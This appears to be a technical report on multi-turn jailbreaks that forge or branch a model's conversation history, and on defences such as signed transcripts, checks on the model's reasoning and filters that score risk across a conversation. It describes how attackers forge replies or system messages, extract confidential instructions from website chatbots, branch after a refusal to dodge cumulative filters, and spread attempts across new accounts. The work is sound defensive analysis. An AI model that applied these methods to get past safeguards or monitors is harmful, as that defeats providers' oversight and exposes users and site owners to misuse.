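In the five-turn example where each request had a 20% chance of success, the attack took an average of 3,905 requests with restarts and 25 with checkpoints. An attacker who invents the first four replies only has to obtain the fifth, which takes five requests on average. This assumes that the model responds to an invented reply as it would to a real one. The model might refuse more often after an invented reply, or the attacker might invent a more useful reply than the model would have written.

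### The Context Compliance Attack

Microsoft published the Context Compliance Attack in March 2025. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes how the attacker adds an invented message in the model's name, so that a harmful answer looks like the natural next step, and then sends a short message of their own. The attacker doesn't need to search for the right wording. The attack works where the client supplies the whole transcript and the model treats it as an accurate record of its earlier replies.

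Russinovich and Salem, who had earlier helped develop Crescendo, tried the attack on models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, Phi, DeepSeek and Yi families. Their 11 tasks ranged from a profane rant about inflation to instructions for making weapons and drugs. They made five attempts at each task, counted the task as a success if any attempt worked, and checked the outputs by hand. The attack worked on at least one task with every model except Llama 2, one of the oldest tested, and for most tasks it succeeded on the first attempt.

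These results don't show how much the invented message helped, because Russinovich and Salem didn't report how often the models complied when asked directly. Some models would probably have written the rant without it.

The models are also old by now. The closest 2026 test, in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues), uses a different attack. An automated search writes whole invented dialogues, and the attacker sends each one in a single request. The researchers sent the 40 most harmful attacks they had found against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, unchanged, to five other models.

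| Target | Attacks that succeeded, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 (90%) |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) |

All 40 dialogues had already worked on another model, so these rates don't show how often a newly written dialogue would succeed. An attacker who adapted the dialogues to each target might also do better. The difference between the Claude models and the others is still much too large to be due to chance. Claude models were among those vulnerable in 2025, so Anthropic may have made them more resistant since then, but the two attacks are too different for us to be sure.

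In April 2026, Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, reported much lower success rates for attacks that attributed invented text to the model, mostly as a prefill. These attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 15.7% of attempts on models whose interfaces accepted such text.

### Chatbots on thousands of websites

An attacker without direct access to a model's programming interface can still send it forged messages if a website passes them on. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that let website owners set up a chatbot based on a commercial model. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024.

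Eight of the 17 plugins kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent some or all of it back with each new message. None checked whether the visitor had changed it. About 8,000 websites used these eight plugins, although not every site had a working chatbot. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites from their full list and found a working chatbot on 125.

All eight plugins let a visitor forge messages from the chatbot, and seven also let a visitor forge system messages, which normally contain the site owner's instructions. Developers train models to follow system messages over user messages, so forging them gave a visitor more authority than a visitor should have.

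Kaya and colleagues tested forged messages on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, trying to get each chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions. Simply asking worked on 1% of the sites. Forging a message from the chatbot worked on 55%, and forging a system message worked on 56%.

A site owner would have had trouble noticing any of this. The plugins' dashboards showed the chatbot's original greeting even if an attacker had replaced it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged. For three of the eight plugins, the owner could find the forged messages in the model provider's logs. For the others, the owner had only a record that differed from the conversation the model had received. Any monitor that relied on such a record could miss the forgeries too.

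In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the developers of all eight plugins, four of whom replied within three days. The developer of the most popular plugin, which about 4,000 sites used, had moved the conversation to its own servers by December. The developer of the second most popular, with about 2,400 sites, replied that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning when it detects them. The other six developers had not fixed the flaw when the study came out, so the only full repair covered about half of the affected sites.

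### Do models trust their own past messages too much?

In *Trojan Horse Prompting*, Duan and Qian (2025) propose that these attacks work because of what they call asymmetric safety alignment. During safety training, a model sees many harmful requests from users and learns to refuse them. The messages attributed to the model are nearly always examples of good behaviour, so it never learns to doubt them. An attacker can therefore get harmful content past the model by presenting it as the model's own message. Kaya and colleagues similarly argue that changing a single label from "user" to "system" creates an input that the training didn't cover.

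Duan and Qian's own experiment adds little support. They attacked one Google image generator and claim their attack succeeded more often than attacks through the user's message, but they show only sample images and give no success rates.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a controlled experiment by Kaya and colleagues. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the role of a shop's sales assistant, and put instructions to break the shop's rules either in the user's message or in a forged message from the assistant. They repeated each test ten times with three versions of the shop's own instructions. These are the averages over all three versions:

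| What the attacker wanted | Success through the user's message | Success through a forged model message |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential instructions | 10% | 40% |
| Help with an unrelated coding task | 3% | 38% |
| Misuse of a notification tool | 38% | 62% |

Forging helped with all three, though not in every case. With the least strict version of the instructions, Google's models revealed the instructions in 83% of tests when the attack came through the user's message and 60% when it came through a forged one. The experiment concerns a shop's rules, and safety training doesn't forbid writing a short program, so a model that easily gives up its role as a sales assistant might still refuse to help with a weapon.

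Two other papers suggest that what a model appears to have said or done earlier affects what it does next. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused became more likely to comply as the user persisted. Compliance kept rising even as the user's messages became less openly harmful, which the paper takes as a sign that earlier compliance leads to more compliance. But the user's earlier messages were still in the transcript and could have had the same effect. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), forged records of an AI agent's earlier reasoning changed its behaviour in up to 100% of trials when the agent had no defence.

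Other results show that models don't always believe statements attributed to them. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims into 15-turn conversations about well-established facts in subjects such as arithmetic and geography. They presented each claim in five ways and measured how often the model's later replies endorsed it.

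| How the model met the false claim | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| As its own earlier reply | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| In a chain of reasoning | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| In a paper cited by the user | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| In what looked like a retrieved expert source | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| As an order to treat it as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

The forged reply was the least effective of the five, and an order in the current message was the most effective. However, these models could already answer correctly, and correcting the mistake was clearly appropriate. An attacker who forges an agreement to help with a harmful task isn't trying to change the model's beliefs. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that models generally trust past messages, but it is less informative about whether a forged message can weaken a refusal.

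Models can also sometimes tell that they didn't write a message attributed to them. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) identified harmless preferences that a model held consistently, such as indie games over blockbusters. They then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions when asked, depending on the method, and never disowned a reply it had written. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the reply as inserted.

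Models' ability to detect forged histories is a weak defence for now. Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue altered conversations without asking them about the alterations, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned them. Some of the models' judgements also depended on superficial clues such as formatting. In one set of coding tasks, Opus 4.6 denied having produced most of its own successful work.

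Forged histories may work because a model continues the pattern in the transcript, whoever wrote it, rather than because it trusts the transcript. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the inserted text was the start of the model's reply. In 28% of cases, Opus 4.5 followed that text and, when asked afterwards, correctly said that it hadn't written it. This would be evidence against trust as the only cause if the model had recognised the text as foreign while replying, but it may have done so only when asked.

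A direct test would place the same supporting text before the same harmful request, once attributed to the user and once to the model. None of these studies ran this test on requests that safety training covers.

### How a signed history works

Checking the transcript before the model reads it lets a provider stop forgery without knowing why it works. Russinovich and Salem suggest either storing the conversation on the provider's server or signing it and letting the client keep it, as do Kaya and colleagues. Russinovich and Salem expect signing to scale better, because storing every user's chats is expensive.

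To sign a conversation, the provider needs a secret key K and a function F that turns the key and a text into a short tag. The same key and text always give the same tag, and any change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. Without K, it is infeasible to work out the right tag for a new text. (Cryptographers call this a message authentication code when the same key makes and checks the tag. A digital signature uses a second, public key for checking, but would work equally well here.)

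The first three turns of the seaside conversation, in which a3 is the refusal, can serve as an example. The provider sends a tag with each reply:

s1 = F(K, u1 a1)

s2 = F(K, u1 a1 u2 a2)

s3 = F(K, u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3)

With the next request, the client sends the transcript, its tag and a new message. The provider recalculates the transcript's tag and rejects the request if the two tags don't match.

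| Transcript the client sends | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| u1 a1 u2 a2 u3 a3 | s3 | Accepted |
| u1 a1 u2 a2 u3, then an invented answer | s3 | Rejected |
| u1 a1 u3 a3, with the second turn cut out | s3 | Rejected |
| u1 a1 u2 a2 | s2 | Accepted |

Each tag has to cover the reply and everything before it. If the provider signed each message separately, the user could take a1, the list of three quiet towns, and put it after u3, the question about the dullest town. The model would then appear to have called all three towns dull, and every message would still have a valid tag. The tag also has to cover who wrote each message and where it begins and ends, or the user could pass off part of their own text as the model's.

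The last row of the table is a branch. The user has removed the refusal by returning to the end of the second turn. The provider accepts the shortened transcript because it made the tag, s2, when the conversation first reached that point. The tag proves that this conversation took place, but not that nothing came after it. A check that uses only the key, the transcript and the tag gives the same result every time, so a transcript that passed once will always pass.

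Signing replies limits an attacker to text the model actually wrote, but the attacker can still choose among several versions of the same turn. A user who regenerates the third reply ten times gets ten replies with valid signatures, and can continue from whichever is most useful.

Signing removes level 4 access (editing or forging turns) but leaves level 3 (branching from any earlier turn). In the five-turn example, this raises the average number of requests an attack needs from five to 25. Preventing branches as well would raise it much more, to 3,905, if the attacker could then only restart the conversation and had to get every reply again.

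### What signatures miss

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) tested this kind of check on altered histories. The check detected all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms. Defences that looked for suspicious patterns in the text flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

A perfect score isn't surprising, because any change to the text gives a different tag. In their September study, Giovanny and colleagues used a similar check that also caught every altered history, but they note that detection was certain because the same program made the changes and ran the check. They also warn that the check fails if an attacker can access the stored tag and calculate a new one, which is why the key has to be secret.

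Signing a conversation history protects only the messages before the current one. A user can still put a made-up account of an earlier conversation in the current message. This may be less effective because the model reads the account as the user's text, but the order to accept a false claim worked in this position. An attacker can also spread a false claim across several messages that look harmless individually, and Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom found that none of their checks detected this.

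Signatures from the model provider would also solve only part of the problem with website chatbots. The provider could use them to reject forged model replies, even if the plugin passed them on. But it can't tell whether a system message at the start of a conversation came from the site owner or from a visitor, so the plugin has to check that itself.

When people run a model on their own computers, no provider is there to check the conversation history. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model, so that it rejects a history without a valid signature. This would require changing the model's design, and a user who controls the software might be able to undo the change.

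Signing would also interfere with some legitimate uses. The program by Barry and Hines that rewrites both sides of a chat would stop working, as would applications that shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary. A provider could sign such changes on request, but would then have to decide which ones to allow. Developers could still delete the latest turn after a refusal, as Anthropic tells them to do when its filters cut off a reply, because this only returns the conversation to an earlier signed state.

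### Are server-held conversations safe?

Microsoft's blog post on the Context Compliance Attack, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, states that products which keep the conversation on their servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, are "not susceptible to this attack". For forgery, this follows from the design if the client can send only new messages in the user's name, because an attacker then can't write the model's replies. In the example, the user can't replace a3 because the server uses its own copy.

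The statement is about products rather than models. Russinovich and Salem found that several GPT models complied with forged histories when the client supplied the transcript, so someone who can't forge a history in ChatGPT may still succeed with a related model elsewhere. The protection also depends on the server rejecting messages that the client sends in the model's name, because otherwise it would store the forgery as part of the conversation.

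ChatGPT still allows branching, because a user can edit u3 to remove the refusal. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan relied on this editing feature when they ran Crescendo by hand. Crescendo needs no forged messages, so neither server-held history nor signatures would stop it. Microsoft's claim is correct for the attack it describes, but doesn't extend to attacks that return to an earlier turn.

A server that holds the conversation could prevent branching by accepting new messages only at the end. With signed histories, the provider could do the same by storing the number of the latest turn it has signed in each conversation and rejecting any older tag. That takes far less space than storing the full transcript, but the provider would no longer be stateless. It would also have to disable the edit and regenerate buttons, and allow for honest clients that resend a request after a lost connection.

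Even then, an attacker could open a new chat and retype the messages that had worked, as in the replays by Wei, Lee and Erichson. The provider could recognise the new chat as another attempt at the same attack only by comparing it with earlier conversations.

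## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handle conversation history in their APIs

In 2026 Anthropic began to check part of the transcript that clients send to its API. The check resembles the signed histories that Russinovich and Salem proposed, but it protects the model's hidden reasoning rather than its replies. Anthropic had also stopped accepting prefill on its newer models. These changes remove one of the five levels of access and make another harder to use, but a client can still return to an earlier turn and continue differently.

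The levels of control here apply to a developer who has an API key and can write any request. A developer can build an app that gives its users much less control. Some developers give users more control than they intended, as did the makers of the website plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied.

### The end of prefill

Anthropic used to recommend prefill, and its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called it a "unique ability" of developers who used Claude. A developer could start the reply with an opening brace to make the model go straight to machine-readable output, or with a character's name to keep it in role during a long game.

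Claude Mythos Preview and all models from the 4.6 generation onward return an error if the request ends with the start of the model's own reply, known as a prefill. Anthropic suggests using instructions in the system prompt instead, or structured outputs, which make the model follow a fixed data format. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the change. Safety is a plausible one, because a prefill supplies the first few tokens of the reply, where standard safety training has most of its effect. Hidden reasoning is another possible reason, since even the older models didn't accept a prefill while their reasoning was on. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models reject a prefill even when reasoning is off.

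Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes one case in which a model that normally rejects prefill accepts it. When Anthropic's filters stop a reply partway through, the refusal can come with a token that lets the client send the unfinished reply once, as a prefill, for a different model to finish. The client has to do this within five minutes, from the same organisation and with the same request. The prefill must be what the first model wrote before it stopped, so an attacker can't choose the words.

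Anthropic is retiring older models that accept any prefill. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) gave November 30 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic plans to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. That would leave Haiku 4.5 as the only model on the API's list with level 5 access. An attacker who wants to prefill a stronger model will have to use one from elsewhere, such as an open model, where the user controls the software.

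### How preserved thinking works

Recent Claude models usually reason before they answer. The API returns this reasoning in what Anthropic calls a thinking block, but the client can read at most a summary written by a different model. The block also contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the client sends back with the next request so that the model can build on it.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API uses an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning to verify that Claude produced it. A client can invent a reply in Claude's name, but not a thinking block to go with it.

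Until September 2026, a client could still put a genuine thinking block into an altered conversation. Anthropic now prevents this with a check it calls preserved thinking. The check ties each block to the system prompt, the list of available tools and all earlier messages. If the client changes any of these, every thinking block after the change fails the check and the API returns an error. The client can instead have the API drop the failing blocks, and the model then answers without that reasoning.

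Anthropic introduced the check on September 1 with Claude Fable 5.1, but only for accounts created on or after August 31. The same rule applies to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The check applies to every account with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9.

Anthropic says the check is meant to hinder distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's output. The company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent such copying, but a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by changing the messages before a thinking block. Anthropic says this technique is common in large campaigns, which can use thousands of fake accounts. It applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there. Anthropic also says a copied model may lack the original's safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development, but it doesn't present the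 check as a defence against jailbreaks of Claude itself.

### Can a client still branch?

Anthropic tells developers to keep a conversation append-only, which means adding to the end and leaving the rest unchanged. Its *Troubleshooting thinking* lists removing a turn among the changes that cause an error. The API still allows branches, because the check that produces this error covers only what comes before each thinking block.

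In the seaside conversation, let t1 to t4 be the thinking blocks that belong to the replies a1 to a4. Applying Anthropic's rules to Fable 5.2 gives these results:

| What the client sends | Result |
|---|---|
| u1 t1 a1 u2 t2 a2, then a new third message | Accepted, with t1 and t2 |
| The same, with one word of u1 changed | Error, or the API drops t1 and t2 |
| u1 t1 a1 u3 t3 a3, with the second turn cut out, then a new message | Error, or the API drops t3 |
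| u1 t1 a1 u2 t2 a2 u3, an invented answer, then u4 | Accepted, with t1 and t2 |
| Any altered history with no thinking blocks | Accepted, without reasoning |

The first row branches from the end of the second turn. Nothing before t1 or t2 has changed, so both pass. The branch omits the refusal in a3 and the reasoning that led to it.

Anthropic doesn't explicitly say in its documentation that clients may branch, but its data storage rules suggest that they can. To reject the branch, the API would need a record that the conversation had once continued past a2, because the request doesn't contain that information. Some customers have an agreement that Anthropic will store none of their prompts or replies. *API and data retention* lists thinking as available to these customers without qualification, but marks as qualified any feature that keeps even a short-lived fingerprint of a request. Opus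 5.5 runs the check and is available under these agreements, so the check can hardly depend on a record of later turns. Fable 5.2 normally requires Anthropic to retain data, so a record would be possible there, but Anthropic describes the same check for both models.

Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, also lets users resume or fork a session, according to *How Claude Code works*, and Anthropic says that preserved thinking doesn't require them to change anything. The API presumably accepts shortened transcripts, because Anthropic instructs developers to remove a turn after a filter has cut off the reply.

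So the attacker still has level 3 access. In the earlier example, where each message had a 20% chance of success, a five-turn attack would still take 25 requests on average. The attacker also keeps the model's reasoning from every turn before the checkpoint.

### Forged replies without forged reasoning

The last two rows of the table are forged histories. In ordinary conversations, Anthropic lets the client leave out thinking blocks from earlier turns, but the client can't remove a block from between two that it keeps. It must also send the blocks back while the model is using tools. An attacker who invents a whole conversation has no thinking blocks to send, so the check has nothing to examine and the Context Compliance Attack is possible in this form.

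An attacker can also add an invented reply to a real conversation, because the API accepts messages written in Claude's name by someone else, which Anthropic's *Messages examples* called "synthetic". Anthropic tells developers to add a turn written by another company's model at the end of the conversation as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier reasoning remains valid. The API has no evident way to distinguish such a turn from one that the user made up.

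Preserved thinking therefore leaves level 4 access in place for the visible conversation, but a client that alters an old message loses the reasoning that came after it. This could hinder an attack if the lost reasoning had made the model more willing to continue, for example by working out how to play a role the attacker had given it, or help if the reasoning had contained doubts about the user's intentions. None of the attack experiments described earlier compared the same conversation with and without the model's past reasoning.

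### Reasoning that works in only one account

With Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, one account can't use another's thinking blocks unless the two are linked, for instance by belonging to the same parent organisation. If an unlinked account sends them, the API drops them without an error and the model answers from the visible text. Anthropic says this protects private information in the encrypted reasoning if someone shares or leaks a transcript, and makes it harder for distillers to continue on a new account after a ban.

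Under a separate rule, the API can drop reasoning from an account that is "no longer in good standing". Anthropic says this also applies to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

In the earlier calculation, where the provider suspended an account at its third refusal, an attacker needed about seven accounts if they could move the conversation to a new account and 214 if they couldn't. When reasoning is tied to the account, the attacker needs a number somewhere between those two, because they can move the messages but not the reasoning.

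Suppose losing the reasoning halves the chance of a good reply, from 20% to 10%, for the rest of the attack. The attacker gets an average of 0.75 good replies on the first account and needs 4.25 more at the lower rate. The whole attack then takes about 46 requests and 14 accounts, which is twice as many accounts as before but still far fewer than 214. For a suspension to be a serious setback, the provider would also have to prevent the attacker from moving the visible conversation to another account.

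Reasoning also doesn't always carry over between models. For example, only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can use each other's thinking blocks, so the API drops them if the client continues the conversation with Opus 5.5. When a model refuses and the client falls back to another, the second model answers without the first one's reasoning. But it still receives the visible messages, so an attacker can build up a conversation with one model and continue it with another.

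### What message threads store

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released a test version of message threads, in which its server keeps the conversation and the client sends only new messages. Anthropic says threads make requests smaller and help replies start sooner. It doesn't describe them as a security feature.

A thread contains the conversation, the system prompt and the tools. According to Anthropic, the server keeps these encrypted in memory and never writes them to permanent storage. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

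The storage time is too short to provide a dependable record of a conversation. A client that wants to continue after a ten-minute break has to send the transcript again, so it needs to keep its own copy, which it can shorten or alter. The description of threads also doesn't rule out a forged history in the first request, because the API accepts earlier messages attributed to both the user and the model.

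It is less clear whether a thread itself can branch. Anthropic says the client continues a thread by giving the identifier of "the previous response in this Thread", which could mean any earlier response or only the latest. This matters little to an attacker, who can branch by sending the shortened transcript without a thread.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has offered server-held conversations for longer, and its Responses API lets clients branch from a stored response. According to its documentation from late 2025, OpenAI stored responses for 30 days by default, and clients could turn storage off.

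OpenAI also had a separate way to store a conversation as one running record, without the 30-day limit. Through the API, a developer could delete messages from this record or add new ones, including messages attributed to the model. A developer who uses a server-held conversation can therefore still forge a reply, unlike a ChatGPT user.

If a client keeps the transcript itself, OpenAI can return the model's reasoning in encrypted form and accept it back with the next request, even for customers who don't allow storage. OpenAI's 2025 guides described no equivalent of Anthropic's check on the messages that precede the reasoning.

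Google made a similar change in December 2025, when it introduced the Interactions API. In the older form of its Gemini API, the client sends the whole conversation with each request. The Interactions API by default stores each exchange and lets the next request refer to it by its identifier. At launch, Google kept these records for 55 days for paying customers and one day for others. Because the client chooses which exchange to continue from, it can presumably continue from the same exchange twice. The client could also turn storage off and send its own version of the history, including turns labeled as the model's.

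Gemini's encrypted reasoning comes in "thought signatures". When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the API returned an error if a client left out a signature that the model needed while using tools. But Google documented a placeholder that developers could use instead when importing a history from another model, so the signatures helped the model continue its reasoning but didn't prove that the history was genuine.

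The table compares the main modes. The OpenAI and Google entries reflect the companies' documentation at the end of 2025, except for OpenAI's branching, which its current guide still describes.

| Provider and mode | Levels 1 and 2: add messages, restart | Level 3: branch | Level 4: forge earlier turns | Level 5: prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, client sends transcript, Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reasoning off |
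| Anthropic, client sends transcript, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes, and earlier reasoning stays valid | Yes, but reasoning after the change is lost | No, except to finish an interrupted reply |
| Anthropic, message thread | Yes | Unclear within the thread, but possible by resending the transcript | Apparently, in the first request | Depends on the model |
| OpenAI, client sends transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | No documented feature |
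| OpenAI, server-held | Yes | Yes | Yes | No documented feature |
| Google, client sends transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Google, server-held | Yes | Apparently | Yes, in the first request | Unclear |

All three companies give developers at least level 4 access in some form. Server-held history doesn't change this, because the client can usually choose not to use it. With any of the three, a developer who wants to protect an app from its users has to keep the conversation on the app's server and accept only new user messages from them.

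### What the restrictions cost honest developers

Applications often edit their own transcripts. The most common case is probably compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary so that a long conversation fits within the model's limit and costs less. If an app summarises the first two turns of the seaside conversation but leaves the third and fourth unchanged, t3 and t4 fail the check because the messages before them have changed. Anthropic expects client-side compaction to be the main reason developers have to adapt their software.

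Alternatively, Anthropic's API can summarise the conversation itself on request and return a signed summary, which the client sends in place of the old messages. Signing its own summaries is one answer to the earlier question of which edits a provider should sign. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the reasoning in the turns that the client keeps can remain valid under certain conditions. However, the client can replace the standard instructions for the summary. The signature can show that the summary came from the API, but not that it includes everything relevant, such as an earlier refusal.

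Some apps also insert a reminder into each turn and remove it afterwards, or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic has added ways to do both without altering earlier messages. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, includes the new form of reminders in its checklist for customers moving to Fable 5.1.

Barry and Hines's editable chat program could still run on Fable 5.2 if it discarded the reasoning that followed the corrected message. It couldn't run at all if the replies themselves had to be signed. Anthropic warns that discarding reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces, and recommends it only as a stopgap while developers update their software.

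Developers already had a financial reason to leave earlier messages unchanged. If a request begins the same way as a recent one, the API can reuse its earlier processing of that part. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for reused input and $10 for new input, so a 200,000-token transcript costs 5 cents instead of $2. An attacker who returns to a recent checkpoint gets the same discount, which makes long conversations cheap to branch.

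**Recovery from errors.** Resending a rejected request doesn't help, because the mismatch is still in the transcript. The client has to restore the original messages, remove the failing blocks, or let the API drop them. Anthropic recommends removing all thinking blocks and retrying once. The error message usually identifies what changed, but an app that doesn't handle the error could leave a user stuck partway through a long task.

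Faults on the provider's side can have similar effects. On January 23, 2026, months before preserved thinking, some requests failed because the API treated the signatures on thinking blocks as invalid. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), customers could avoid the problem by not moving conversations between Anthropic's own API and the cloud services offering Claude. After the repair, replies produced on one platform during the fault could still cause errors on another. A stricter check gives a provider more ways to reject an honest client's transcript by mistake.

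**Safety testing.** The auditing tool Petri can still return a model to a checkpoint, but researchers who edit earlier messages now lose some of the model's reasoning. A test with an altered history may therefore put the model in a different condition from a real conversation with the same visible text. Researchers also can't prefill newer models' responses with a harmful opening to see how they continue.

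Repeated tests have also become harder to control. Recent Claude models return an error if the client changes the temperature, and the API version that Anthropic released on October 21, 2026 rejects any temperature setting on every model. This prevents attackers from raising the temperature to get more varied retries, but it also prevents researchers from lowering it to make results more repeatable.

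A developer may want to delete a password or a customer's address from a stored transcript. The model's encrypted thinking blocks can contain the same information, and the developer can't read them to check. Anthropic therefore advises developers to remove every thinking block after the first place where the information appears. If the password was in the first message of a long task, the model loses all its earlier reasoning.

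Encryption helps customers who require that nothing be stored, because the client holds the reasoning and Anthropic doesn't have to. These customers can use preserved thinking on Opus 5.5. Their no-storage agreements don't cover message threads, even though the server keeps threads only in memory, for at most an hour after their last use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 normally require 30 days of data retention for reasons unrelated to the check.

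A provider might be able to keep the small record it needs to prevent branching even under a no-storage agreement. Anthropic already offers customers with these agreements a tool that briefly keeps a fingerprint of a request, without the text, to compare with the next request. A provider could use a similar fingerprint to detect that a client had gone back to an earlier turn, but it would then have to distinguish an attacker from a programmer who had forked a coding session.

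## Defences that track risk within one conversation

A filter that judges each message alone can miss a multi-turn attack, because every message may look harmless. Researchers have therefore built a growing number of defences that read the whole transcript and look for a build-up of risk. Some of them stop far more attacks than older filters do. But an attacker can undermine these defences by returning to an earlier turn, because the turns after it are then missing from the current transcript, which may be all the filter reads. In most tests of these defences, the attacker couldn't go back further than the latest turn.

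### A running score

The simplest defence of this kind is a filter that scores the risk of each turn and blocks the conversation when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and an attacker's four turns score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total is 0.6 after the third turn and 1.1 after the fourth, so the filter blocks the conversation at the fourth turn.

The attacker then returns to the end of the third turn, where the total is 0.6 again, and rewords the last message so that it scores 0.3. The new total is 0.9, so the message passes.

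If the last message makes sense without the third turn, the attacker can return to the end of the second turn and send it there unchanged, for a total of 0.8. The reply from the third turn is no longer in the transcript, but the attacker has already read it.

A filter that also counted abandoned turns would block both moves:

| What the attacker does | Total for the current transcript | Total for every turn sent |
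|---|---|---|
| Sends the four turns | 1.1, blocked | 1.1, blocked |
| Then returns to the third turn and rewords the last message | 0.9, passes | 1.4, blocked |
| Or returns to the second turn and sends the last message unchanged | 0.8, passes | 1.6, blocked |

The same rule can block an honest user. Suppose a parent asks two questions about household chemicals, scoring 0.1 and 0.2, and then a third, scoring 0.2, about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The parent edits the third question three times, to correct a brand name, then to add a product, then to ask for a shorter answer. The transcript never scores more than 0.5. But if the filter counts every version, the total rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and the filter blocks the fourth version.

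A more lenient rule would count only the highest-scoring version of each turn. The parent would stay at 0.5, and the attacker who rewords the fourth turn would stay at 1.1. But one clumsy wording would count against the user for the rest of the conversation. If the parent's first version had scored 0.8, the total would have been 1.1, and no later edit could have lowered it. Under either rule, an attacker could reset the total to zero by opening a new chat.

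*HRGuard* (2026) describes a gate against manipulation in conversations with AI agents. The gate closes if a single turn's score or the running total is too high, or if a turn breaks a fixed rule. With Llama 3.2 3B, the full policy closed the gate 49.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the fixed rules alone. Leaving out the running total made almost no difference because the attackers' individual turns already scored well above the limits. A running total is useful mainly against attackers who keep every turn's score low, and this test had few of them. The test also applied the rules to existing scores, with no attacker who could respond to a block, so its results are for linear interaction.

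Averaging the scores would be worse than adding them. The four turns in the example average 0.275, and ten more turns that score zero would bring the average below 0.08. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) avoids this dilution by having each check return a yes-or-no result and blocking the turn if any check finds danger.

### Scoring the user's messages

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrowed a method from control theory, which engineers use to keep a machine such as a robot within safe limits. Their filter converts each user message into a list of numbers, uₖ, that represents its meaning. A small neural network f then updates a running summary of the conversation, xₖ, which starts at zero:

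xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Before the chat model answers a message, a second network estimates how likely the answer is to receive each of five danger ratings. Only the highest rating counts as unsafe. The filter calculates

h = P(unsafe) − P(the most likely safe rating)

and blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where η is a safety margin. With η = 0, it blocks when the unsafe rating is at least as likely as any of the safe ones.

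The summary depends only on the user's messages, so regenerating the chat model's reply doesn't change the score. Returning to the end of the second turn restores x₂ exactly, with no record of the later messages.

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 200 HarmBench behaviours with three attacks: ActorAttack (an earlier name for ActorBreaker), Crescendo and a third called Opposite-day. These are the results for GPT-4o:

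| | No filter | η = 0 | η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 60.0% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| Crescendo success | 56.5% | 48.5% | 26.0% |
| Opposite-day success | 72.5% | 64.5% | 32.5% |
| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 87.0% | 85.1% | 62.7% |

The stricter setting stops many more attacks, but it also blocks many harmless questions. Hu and colleagues counted a blocked exam question as a wrong answer, so the strict filter must have blocked more than a quarter of the questions that GPT-4o could answer. They attribute this to unfamiliar questions that arrive without context. The filter interfered less with other harmless uses. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

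The attackers had up to eight turns. If the chat model refused a message that the filter had passed, the turn didn't count and the attacker wrote another message. Attackers could therefore retry after some refusals, but Hu and colleagues describe no way to return to an earlier turn, so their results apply to linear conversations with retries.

One of their examples shows how little a message may have to change to pass the filter. In a conversation about heist films, meant to end in a plan for a robbery, the filter blocked a message with h = 0.0002. Its replacement scored −0.0009 and passed. The filter still worked that time, because the judge model gave the new reply 3 out of 5, too low to count as a successful attack.

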